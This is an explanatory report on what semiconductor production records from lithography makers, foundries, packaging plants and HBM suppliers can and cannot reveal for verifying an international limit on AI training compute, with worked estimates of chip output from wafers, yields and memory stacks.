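# What Chip Production Data Can and Cannot Show About AI Training Runs

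## How AI chips are made and what a treaty might need to know

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for training or running artificial intelligence models in data centers. Developing a leading model takes thousands of these chips working together for months, and only a few companies can make them. Equipment makers, chip factories, packaging plants and memory makers all keep records of a chip's production up to the finished package ("upstream data"). If governments ever agree to limit the training of powerful AI models, they will want some way to check on each other, and upstream data is an obvious place to look. But this data covers only the hardware, not the training that a treaty would limit.

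As of early December 2026, no binding treaty of this kind exists. The United States and China have made only general statements. In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work in practice (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

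Ideas for checking an agreement are much further along than the diplomacy. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (amodo) connects this request to the need for verification between the US and China. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The newest proposal, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), came out four days after Bessent spoke. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the measures in eight detailed proposals, one of which lists up to a hundred separate policies, and finds that six of the eight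 would track chip production.

### From lithography machine to training run

Nvidia designs AI chips but owns no factory to make them. Companies like this are called "fabless", and they pay a foundry, such as TSMC, to manufacture their designs. The foundry's factory is called a fab, and its most demanding equipment is the lithography machine, which uses light to print the chip's pattern onto silicon. ASML, a Dutch company, builds these machines and sells them to chipmakers.

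*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023) describes how a fab prints a chip's pattern onto a wafer, a thin polished disc of very pure silicon. The fab first coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a reticle, a plate carrying the designer's pattern, and shrinks the image onto the wafer. Etching opens up the printed shapes, and the fab repeats the cycle for each layer. According to ASML's *How microchips are made*, a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, while older deep ultraviolet machines print the rest. ASML says the whole process takes hundreds of steps and up to four months.

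A diamond saw then cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon used in individual chips. A standard 300-millimeter wafer can hold thousands of small dies but only a few dozen large ones, such as those for AI processors. Some dies fail testing, and the share that pass is called the yield.

A bare die can't be used for AI work without fast memory right beside it. Memory makers supply this as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks into a single unit, and TSMC's version is called CoWoS. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists TSMC and Samsung as the makers of the wafers for its products, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as the memory suppliers. Upstream data covers production only as far as the finished package.

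After that, the chip passes to contract manufacturers. Nvidia lists Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet as firms that assemble and test its final products. They and the server makers mount chips on boards, boards in servers and servers in racks. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), this part of the chain is much harder to follow than the earlier part because so many components go into it and because some of the work happens close to the data centers, in countries such as Mexico.

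Cloud companies, AI developers and other buyers install the racks in data centers and wire them together into clusters. A cluster is the computing equipment inside the building, so one data center can hold several clusters. Engineers at an AI developer then load their code and data onto a cluster, which their company may own or rent, and start a training run. By then the chip may have had three or four owners or holders since it left the packaging plant, but the foundry dealt with only one customer, the designer.

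### Measuring a training run

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the training data well. Inference is using the trained model to answer questions. Nvidia sells the same computing platform for both.

The usual measure of a training run is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which is easily confused with FLOP, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. The two relate as distance does to speed. If all the chips work equally efficiently, 10,000 of them running for 100 days do the same amount of arithmetic as 100,000 running for 10 days.

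Chips differ in speed, so a plain count can mislead. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. A chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

A training compute threshold is a limit in FLOP above which a training run is banned, needs a license or is monitored. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros). A general-purpose model trained with more than that is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. A US executive order that is no longer in force set a reporting threshold ten times higher. Proposals for an international agreement set very different thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by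 the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI, and Koopmanschap and Barten list its ban as starting at 10^24 FLOP. Two of the other proposals they compare set their bans at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research center, gives several practical reasons to measure the amount of computation used to train a model, even though the worry is about what the model can do. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, and outsiders such as cloud companies may be able to check it without seeing trade secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold applies mainly to the richest developers. The study also warns that the link between training compute and ability has weakened, partly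 because newer models gain a good deal from extra computation while answering.

That last point matters for a treaty. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the European and American thresholds and the emerging British benchmarks do not account for inference. In Ansari's example, a model that had to answer in one pass would need 10^26 FLOP of training to reach a given capability. It might need only 10^24 if it could try many times or reason at length before answering. A developer could then stay well under a training limit and make up the difference by running inference on chips that no training rule covers.

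### Where, what and when

A government checking a limit on training would want to know where computing power is gathered, what it is being used for, and when.

How much a treaty's inspectors need to know depends on how the treaty defines its limit. Some proposals cap the speed of a cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten list bans above 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP/s, and in the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring starts at 16 H100s. To check a cap on speed, an inspector needs to know which chips sit together and how fast they are, regardless of whether they are training a model, serving customers or idle. Checking a cap on total FLOP requires far more information. The inspector has to know which chips took part in a particular run, how heavily they were used and for how long, and that the cluster's other work was not part of that run.

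Developers can spread one training run over several sites (distributed training), so no single building has to look large enough to matter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by defining chips in many places as one cluster if a single entity controls them.

Upstream data can show how many AI chips the industry could make, which depends on its machines, fabs and packaging lines, and how many it did make. These numbers can be far apart, since a fab may run below capacity or make phone processors instead. A foundry also knows whose design each wafer carries, because it has to print from the designer's pattern. But this doesn't identify who will use the chips, and Nvidia's designs go to many different users.

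A production record gives only the earliest date a chip could have been used. Nvidia builds finished products and holds inventory ahead of expected demand, so a chip may sit in a warehouse before it is installed. Once installed, it may train one company's model in spring and serve another company's customers in autumn, and the factory's records will not show the change.

Koopmanschap and Barten treat tracking new chips, finding chips already hidden, and monitoring what known chips do as separate jobs. Upstream data is clearly useful for tracking new chips. It may also help with the search for hidden ones by showing how many there are to find, but it offers almost nothing for monitoring use. Baker and colleagues warn that an inspector who has found a data center is still far from knowing what its chips are doing, and a production count does not even show where the data center is.

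### Declared and undeclared computing power

Most of the proposals assume that owners and users of large clusters would first have to declare what they have and what they do with it, and that inspectors would then test those declarations. Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organization RAND, set out the clearest version. Their scheme covers only large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months.

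Verification means checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules, then checking that there are no undeclared uses. If both conditions hold, every large use of computing power complies. Each check has two parts because there are two ways to cheat on it.

A company's declaration of a training run may be false, so the inspector has to confirm that the declared work is what the chips actually did (subgoal 1.A). A true declaration can still describe a violation. For example, a company might accurately list training data that includes prohibited biological sequences, hoping that nobody notices them. The inspector must therefore also test whether the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require (1.B).

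Undeclared use can happen inside a known cluster. Ruling this out (2.A) calls for compute accounting, which compares the chip-hours a party had available with the chip-hours whose use inspectors have verified. Suppose a company declares 20,000 chips for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. If verified work explains 40 million of them, the remaining 3.2 million would be enough to run about 1,500 chips for the whole period. Whether that is enough to worry about depends on the treaty's threshold.

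The other possibility is an undeclared cluster (2.B), either inside a known data center or somewhere else. Baker and colleagues also include large, scattered collections of chips in this category.

A cheater will target the weakest of these checks, so the whole system is roughly as strong as that check. Cheating can also be split up, so that a little unexplained time in a declared cluster and a modest hidden cluster might each fall below the threshold but together exceed it. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the level that counts as a violation.

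Declarations of ownership would be easier to obtain than declarations of use. They mostly cover who has how many chips and where, while declarations of use involve model weights and algorithms, which are a developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases, which were surely more sensitive. One way to organize ownership declarations is a chip registry, which lists each chip's identifier, owner and location.

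Upstream data would be most useful alongside such a registry, for finding undeclared clusters. Suppose production records show that a million chips were made, and owners have declared 950,000. The other 50,000 might be broken, in transit, in a warehouse, or in use at an undeclared site. Inspectors would know how many chips to ask about, provided the production figure was accurate.

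## What equipment makers, foundries and memory makers record

No single company knows how many AI chips the world makes. Equipment makers count machines, foundries count wafers, packaging plants count assembled chips, and memory makers count stacks of memory chips. These firms publish some totals, but most of the detail an inspector would want is a trade secret. Governments already receive a little of this detail.

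### Equipment makers

ASML is the only company that makes EUV machines, so its sales records cover every one in the world. For each machine, ASML knows who bought it, where its engineers installed it and how many wafers an hour it should process. The public figures are much less detailed. ASML (2026) reported selling 300 new and 27 used lithography machines of all types in 2025; the 535 systems in its annual report also include machines that measure and inspect wafers. For the first quarter of 2026, heise online's *Lithography systems* (2026) gives 67 new and 12 refurbished machines, with South Korea as the largest customer country. Sales by country don't show which fab has the machines.

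ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, lists a speed of 220 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E, its current EUV machine for mass production. (The chief executive says 230 in the same document.) Anyone who has a list of a fab's machines can use this to work out the most the fab could produce:

maximum wafers = machines × wafers per hour × hours × uptime ÷ EUV exposures per wafer

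Uptime is the share of time the machines are working. Exposures per wafer is the number of times each wafer goes through an EUV machine.

Suppose a fab runs ten of these machines for a 30-day month, or 720 hours, with 90 percent uptime, and each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures. The machines can then make 10 × 220 × 720 × 0.9 = 1,425,600 exposures, enough for about 71,000 wafers.

The ceiling depends heavily on the number of exposures per wafer. With 15 exposures it rises to about 95,000 wafers, and with 25 it falls to 57,000. Using the chief executive's figure for speed instead of the listed one adds less than 5 percent. The foundry knows the exact number of exposures because it designed the process, but ASML has to ask or estimate.

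Real output will usually be lower than the ceiling, which an inspector can accept. A ceiling that is too low is worse, because real production could go unnoticed. This could happen if the machine list is out of date. ASML has upgraded NXE:3800E machines in customers' fabs to the full 220 wafers an hour, so a machine may now be faster than it was on delivery. A machine may also have a new owner, since about 95 percent of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use and many customers sell the ones they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these, but two other companies could trade a machine without involving ASML.

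The delivery address can also mislead. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) described how Chinese companies got around US limits on chipmaking equipment. A supplier could deliver a machine to a warehouse, and the owner could later move it into any fab. SMIC, China's leading foundry, connected two of its fabs with a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. One fab was under US restrictions, while the other could import equipment for making older types of chip. A supplier's records would place a machine in the second fab even if it was processing wafers for the first.

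Export controls kept EUV machines out of China, but SMIC was still making AI chips for Huawei. Chipmakers can print fine patterns with older deep ultraviolet machines by exposing the same layer several times, though this is slower and more complicated. An upper limit based only on EUV machines would therefore wrongly put China's AI chip output at zero.

ASML has some information about its machines after it sells them. Its *Annual Report 2025* mentions support engineers who use machine diagnostics to plan maintenance. The company also knew that customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of EUV machine, known as High NA, by the end of 2025. If ASML has similar counts for each machine, they would be much better evidence than a ceiling, because they would measure what the machines did.

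Machine counts still wouldn't show which chips were made. The count would be the same whether all 71,000 wafers in the example carried AI processors or phone processors. Many of the machines don't make processors; memory makers accounted for most of ASML's revenue in early 2026, heise online reported.

### Foundries

The foundry knows which chips it makes, because every design needs its own mask set (the reticles for all its layers) and the foundry has to track which mask set each batch of wafers uses. It also records wafer starts (blank wafers entering production), finished wafers, yield and the customer who pays. The counts are exact, and the foundry has them long before a chip reaches a data center. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, a set of estimates from a research group, assumes that about 10 weeks pass between a finished wafer and the sale of an AI chip made from it. Wafer starts are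 recorded months earlier, before the wafers are processed.

A foundry knows less about what a chip can do. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export control rule, says that contracts may forbid the foundry to analyze a customer's design file, and that it's hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

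But the foundry necessarily knows the size of the die and the node, which is the generation of manufacturing process, named in nanometers. Anyone with these two facts can estimate the transistor count without opening the design file, by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the node can fit into a square millimeter. For example, an 800-square-millimeter die at 100 million transistors per square millimeter has about 80 billion transistors.

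The foundry's records normally trace chips only as far as the designer, the only customer it deals with. The foundry can report how many dies of a certain Nvidia design it made, but not who bought the servers that contain them.

Some designers' names reveal more than others about who will use a chip. Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centers, so knowing that a die is theirs is good evidence of who will use it. But the foundry order may be in another company's name. Epoch AI explains that Broadcom has long been Google's partner on its chips, and that Amazon gets help from outside firms such as Marvell and Alchip. An inspector who sorted a foundry's wafers by paying customer could easily put Google's chips under Broadcom.

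Customers can also lie about who they are ordering for. The Bureau of Industry and Security reported persistent attempts to evade its controls through intermediaries and shell companies. Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of TSMC wafers through the chip designer Sophgo and its affiliate Bitmain.

### Packaging plants and memory makers

Packaging plants come closest to counting AI chips directly. They record how many units they assembled, how many passed testing and what each package contains.

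The contents of a finished chip matter because its dies can look harmless at the foundry. If a customer orders dies with 25 billion transistors each and a separate packaging company joins two of them, the finished chip has 50 billion transistors, and the foundry may never learn this. TSMC packages many AI chips itself, so it knows what they contain. When a foundry ships its wafers to an outside packager, it has to rely on what the packager or the customer tells it.

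Packaging also destroys some chips. If it fails, the plant may have to scrap the die and the memory already attached to it. Counts of dies and memory stacks therefore overstate the number of finished chips unless someone corrects for these losses.

Finished AI chips are easy to recognize, at least for now. Notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It say the chips can be identified by their large amounts of HBM and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic in AI models. Phone chips made with the same process lack this combination. The notes say designs will change, so an inspector's description of an AI chip would need regular updates.

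Memory makers know how many HBM stacks they delivered, of what generation and capacity, and to which customer. These records give a second upper limit on the number of chips made, one that doesn't depend on the foundry. If a chip needs eight stacks, 8 million stacks are enough for at most a million chips. In practice the calculation is less exact, because different chips need different numbers of stacks and buyers can stockpile stacks. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026, and Epoch AI assumes that HBM was the main item in the part meant for data center chips. The memory maker can't track a stack once it is inside a package.

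The draft treaty's notes suggest monitoring HBM, processor dies, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with EUV machines. Monitoring several steps helps partly because different companies keep the records. If a foundry hid a tenth of its AI wafers, the memory maker's records would show more HBM delivered than the declared chips needed, and the foundry would need the memory maker's help to hide the mismatch.

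Comparing records across companies is a weaker check when one owner controls several steps in production, because that owner could keep false records consistent much more easily. According to Patel and colleagues, by 2024 Huawei controlled firms in materials, equipment, optics, chip design and chip manufacturing.

### Public figures and trade secrets

Most of the public figures are amounts of money rather than numbers of chips. TSMC reports its wafer revenue by node every quarter. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned about $8.0 billion from 3-nanometer wafers and $10.1 billion from the 5-nanometer family, and leading AI chips use one or the other. The accounts don't give the number of wafers, the price each customer paid or the share that carried AI chips. TSMC doesn't directly disclose its packaging capacity either.

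HBM makers report their sales in different ways. Micron said that its HBM revenue had passed $1 billion in one quarter of its 2025 fiscal year. SK Hynix said that in the last quarter of 2024, HBM made up 40 percent of its revenue from DRAM, the broader class of memory that includes HBM. Analysts can estimate chip counts from figures like these, but they have to guess at prices and market shares.

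TSMC knows exactly how many wafers it has made for each customer, because it needs those numbers to schedule its fabs and send bills. It has good commercial reasons to keep its records private. Rival foundries could learn about its costs from its yields and prices, and a chip designer's competitors could learn from the designer's orders what it expects to sell in the following months. An inspector with a legal right to the records wouldn't need estimates, but the companies would want strong guarantees about who else could see them.

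### What already reaches governments

Governments learn about some equipment sales through export licensing. ASML needs a license from the Dutch government to export its immersion machines, the more advanced of its deep ultraviolet models, outside the European Union. Since January 2025 the Dutch rules have also covered certain machines that measure and inspect wafers.

The United States collects some foundry data under the January 2025 rule. The country had restricted exports of powerful AI chips to China since 2022, but foundries still relied heavily on customers' descriptions of their own designs. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit, and that customers might misstate their chips' performance.

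The new rule made suspicion the default. It covers processors and other logic chips made at the 16/14-nanometer node or a more advanced one. Foundries and packaging companies must presume that any such chip is a restricted data center chip, which means that they need a license to export it to any country. They can overcome the presumption in three ways:

- The chip's designer is "approved" or "authorized".
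- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo (which include China), and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company attests to the same thing.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The agency chose these tests because companies can check them. A foundry immediately knows the node and can work out the transistor count with the packaging company.

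Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google's parent Alphabet. Authorized designers are other companies based in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate on export controls, provided they agree to supply information about themselves and their chips.

Foundries must report every quarter on the restricted chips they make for authorized designers, and each report is due a month after the quarter ends. It includes the designer's name and address, a vetting form, the product names and the quantity sold. The reports contain much of what a treaty would need from a foundry, and they show that foundries can supply such data regularly.

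However, foundries don't have to file these reports for approved designers. The US government therefore gets quarterly figures for smaller and newer companies but not for Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips. This gap results from policy, and the agency has said it may require reports on approved designers if they raise security concerns. Even if foundries reported on every designer, the product entries wouldn't cover the designers' own customers.

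The rule was still in effect in mid-2026, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier (2026). It is less clear how strictly the government applies it. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* covers a House member's call for enforcement. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for authorized designers to apply for approved status from April 13 to December 31. Under the original terms, a company that applies after the deadline keeps its authorized status for only 180 days.

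From November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) left designers in countries that need a license for advanced AI chips with fewer ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the change applies to designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. Foundries can no longer rely on such a customer's own statement of a chip's performance. On November 22, Morales (2026) wrote in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that TSMC had reportedly stopped some deliveries in response, which could affect chips for phones, televisions and cars.

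The US government also gets some data on Nvidia's volumes through export rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began to consider exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Exporters have to certify that these sales won't take foundry capacity away from US customers, and must keep shipments to China to no more than 50 percent of the US volume. To show this, they have to reveal something about how many chips they sell.

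None of these American reports covers production at Chinese foundries. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2024 that SMIC had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips. SMIC must have its own counts of wafers and yields, but a treaty between the United States and China would have to give inspectors access to them.

### The records compared

| Record | Holder | What it proves | What it leaves open |
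|---|---|---|---|
| Machines sold, with buyer, site and rated speed | Equipment maker | The most wafers a fab could process, given its uptime and exposures per wafer | Which chips the fab makes, how many, and whether the machine has moved |
| Machine diagnostics and service data | Equipment maker, fab | That a machine is in use, and possibly how many wafers it has processed | Which designs those wafers carried |
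| Wafer starts and finished wafers, by mask set | Foundry | How many dies of each design entered and left production | How many became working chips, and what the finished package can do |
| Customer of record | Foundry | Who ordered and paid for the wafers | Whether that customer was acting for someone else, and who bought the finished systems |
| Yield and test results | Foundry, packaging plant | How many dies and packages work | Where the working chips went |
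| Units assembled and their contents | Packaging plant | How many AI chips exist as finished packages, with their approximate transistor count and memory | Who owns them, where they are and what they run |
| HBM stacks delivered | Memory maker | A separate ceiling on the number of AI chips | How many stacks are in storage, and which chips used the rest |
| Quarterly reports under the January 2025 rule | US government, foundry | Quantities of restricted chips sold for authorized designers | Chips from approved designers such as Nvidia, chips from Chinese foundries, and all final users |

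## Estimating chip output from production data

Companies keep their exact production counts private, but outsiders can try to estimate them from revenue, prices and published specifications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) presents the most detailed public attempt. Its model includes three components of an AI chip: advanced logic wafers (the 5- and 3-nanometer wafers that carry the processor dies), CoWoS packaging and HBM. It covers four American designers, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, for every quarter of 2024 and 2025.

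For each component, the model compares how much the suppliers made with how much the four designers used. If the designers seem to have used more than the suppliers made, there must be a mistake somewhere. If they used less, the rest may have gone to other customers or into storage, the suppliers may have had spare capacity, or the model may be wrong.

### What the suppliers made

Epoch AI estimates how many wafers TSMC produces by dividing its revenue by an estimated price per wafer. At $17,500 a wafer, the $10.08 billion that TSMC earned from the 5-nanometer family in the last quarter of 2025 comes to about 576,000 wafers. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has 90 percent of the world's capacity at these nodes, which would put the world total at about 640,000. For 3-nanometer wafers, at $20,000 each, the same method gives 400,000 from TSMC and 445,000 worldwide.

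The price of a 5-nanometer wafer is a guess, which Epoch AI puts between $16,000 and $19,000. The lower price would mean 630,000 wafers from TSMC, and the higher price would mean about 530,000.

For packaging, the model uses analysts' figures for TSMC's capacity at the end of each year and assumes steady growth in between. The unit of CoWoS capacity is the packaging wafer, which yields several finished packages. TSMC could process 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. The midpoints of these ranges give an average of about 54,000 a month, or 645,000 for 2025. Because this figure is based on capacity, it overstates output for any month in which some lines stood idle.

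The model estimates the HBM market in dollars by dividing one memory maker's HBM revenue by its market share. A maker with $2 billion in HBM sales and a 20 percent share, for example, would imply a $10 billion market. This method puts the world market at $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2024 and $11.2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The 2025 quarters total about $35 billion, which matches Micron's figure for the market that year. Epoch AI trusts the annual totals more than any single quarter's figure because the quarterly figures depend heavily on one research firm's estimates of market share.

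### What the designers used

Demand-side estimates start from sales. Nvidia publishes its revenue from AI computing products every quarter. Epoch AI splits this revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives said about each quarter, and divides each part by an average price to estimate the number of chips sold. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, it assumes a price between $25,000 and $32,000. It estimates Google's chips less directly, from Broadcom's revenue, and bases its count of Amazon's main chip on a total that Amazon announced.

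The model then adds chips that the designers had made but not sold, and converts the result into components. For logic, it uses this formula:

logic wafers = units ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

Units are finished chips, and the two yields are the shares of dies and of assembled packages that pass testing. If a chip contains two dies, the number of dies per wafer has to be halved first. The calculation for CoWoS is similar but uses packages per wafer instead of dies per wafer. For HBM, the model multiplies the number of chips by the memory per chip and the price per gigabyte, then divides by the packaging yield.

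Epoch AI counts chips from sales rather than factory data, then checks whether the factories could have made that many. An inspector with a foundry's records would use the formula in the other direction, to calculate the number of chips from the number of wafers.

### From wafers to finished chips

Take Nvidia's B200, which contains two dies of about 800 square millimeters each. Epoch AI puts the die yield between 40 and 70 percent, with 60 percent the most likely value, and the packaging yield between 65 and 95 percent. The number of dies on a wafer follows from geometry, using a standard approximation:

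dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)

d is the usable diameter of the wafer and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's usable area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. A 300-millimeter wafer loses about 3 millimeters around its edge, so d is 294. For an 800-square-millimeter die, the formula gives 84.9 − 23.1, or about 62 dies.

Suppose a foundry's records show 10,000 finished wafers of B200 dies. The calculation then runs as follows:

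- The wafers hold 10,000 × 62 = 620,000 dies.
- At a die yield of 60 percent, 372,000 of them work, which is enough for 186,000 chips.
- At a packaging yield of 80 percent, the plant ends up with about 149,000 finished chips.

Costs offer a quick check on the 62 dies. Epoch AI prices a wafer at $17,000, so a working die costs about $457 and a pair costs $914. That is 14 percent of a B200's $6,400 production cost. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* puts logic's share at less than 15 percent.

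The yields make a large difference to the answer. The table shows how many finished chips the same 10,000 wafers would produce:

| Die yield | Packaging yield 65% | Packaging yield 80% | Packaging yield 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 81,000 | 99,000 | 118,000 |
| 60% | 121,000 | 149,000 | 177,000 |
| 70% | 141,000 | 174,000 | 206,000 |

The highest figure is about two and a half times the lowest, even though the wafer count is exact. The figures in the corners of the table are unlikely, since both yields would have to be at their extremes at once. Yields also change over time. Packaging for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, had low yields at first, and a design change fixed the main problem in late 2024. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95 to 99 percent for the older version of CoWoS that Nvidia used for the H100's generation, so packaging adds very little uncertainty to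 estimates for those chips.

Memory records can narrow the range. A B200 has eight stacks of HBM, so a plant that tries to assemble 186,000 of them uses about 1.49 million stacks. An inspector who knew that number wouldn't need the die yield, because dividing it by eight gives the number of packages the plant started. Only the packaging yield would remain uncertain, and the range would shrink to between 121,000 and 177,000. The packaging plant's test results would remove that uncertainty too.

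Even an exact count of dies may not show which products they became. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Nvidia builds spare parts into its dies and can switch off a faulty section by blowing tiny electrical fuses, so many imperfect dies are still usable. Nvidia also made the A800, which it could legally sell to China, from the same die as the A100 by using the fuses to slow the connections between chips.

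### How well the estimates hold up

Epoch AI compares its wafer counts with those of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped 215,000, 285,000, 300,000 and 385,000 3-nanometer wafers in the four quarters of 2025. Epoch AI's figures are higher by 13, 6, 11 and 4 percent. One likely reason is that Epoch AI's model uses the same price of $20,000 per wafer all year. Price may not explain the whole difference, because closing the first-quarter gap would require an average price of about $22,700, slightly above the top of Epoch AI's own range. Both estimates come from outside TSMC, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is close to the actual count.

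Export controls provided a test of the cost estimates. In April 2025 the United States restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so dividing the $1.9 billion by the production cost of an H20 gives the number of chips. Epoch AI gets 600,000 to 700,000, which implies a cost of roughly $2,700 to $3,200 each. Independent reports of the number of unsold H20s fall in the same range.

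This is good evidence that the total cost is about right, though errors in the parts could cancel out. Memory prices matter most. According to Epoch AI, memory made up 52 percent of the four designers' component spending in early 2024 and 63 percent by the end of 2025.

Nvidia's own shipment totals allow a more direct check. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips, not counting China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. Its combined total is only about 2 percent too low, but its Blackwell count is 15 percent too low. Such errors are easy to make when a company reports revenue for all its chips together and analysts have to divide it among them.

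The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip was much further off. Epoch AI first estimated that Amazon had received about 2.5 million of them by the end of 2025, based largely on the size of two data center sites. In a note in its data from January 2026, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that the number was above 2 million. In February, Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million, and Epoch AI cut its estimate the following month.

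A forecast based on production had come closer. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Epoch AI now estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. One good forecast could be luck, but packaging allocations have the advantage of covering every chip of a design, wherever it ends up, while data center sites do not.

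Packaging estimates for the other designers mostly agree. JP Morgan put Nvidia's use of CoWoS in 2024 at 192,000 wafers, and Epoch AI puts it at 187,000. For AMD in 2025, their estimates are 52,000 and 55,000. They differ more for Google in 2024, where JP Morgan's estimate is 70,000 and Epoch AI's is 51,000. JP Morgan counts these wafers under Broadcom, which also works on chips for Meta, so the two estimates may not cover the same products.

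Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation to express its uncertainty. A computer picks a plausible value at random for every uncertain input, calculates the result and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 90 percent of the results form a 90 percent confidence interval. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that the upper end of most intervals for chip counts is about twice the lower end.

Nvidia's intervals tend to be narrower. In the January 2026 data, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold 791,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter of 2024, with an interval from 676,000 to 930,000. For Google's TPU v5e in the same quarter, the estimate was 358,000, with an interval from 216,000 to 535,000. These intervals reflect only the errors the modelers anticipated, and the Trainium2 episode showed that there can be others.

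### Which component is the best signal

In 2025 the four AI chip designers used about 10 percent of advanced logic capacity, 87 percent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity and 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. Most of the logic wafers went into phones and computers. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometer wafers than all four designers combined.

An inspector looking for AI chips would therefore learn more from packaging and memory data than from wafer totals. A 10 percent error in a count of all advanced wafers is as large as the four designers' entire share, while a 10 percent error in a CoWoS count would be about a ninth of what those designers used. Lithography records have the same weakness as wafer totals.

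Shifting a small share of wafers to AI chips can also produce a large number of them. One percent of the world's 5-nanometer-family wafers in 2025 was about 24,000 wafers, enough for roughly 360,000 B200s at the middle yields from the example above. A shift of that size would be hard to see in total wafer output, but the extra chips would need about 3.6 million stacks of HBM, which would be much easier to detect.

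The HBM supply that the model can't assign to the four designers can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, this remainder was 36 percent of all HBM, and the unassigned share was worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them about 7 million stacks that month alone, which Epoch AI values at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. The remainder fell to 15 percent in the next quarter.

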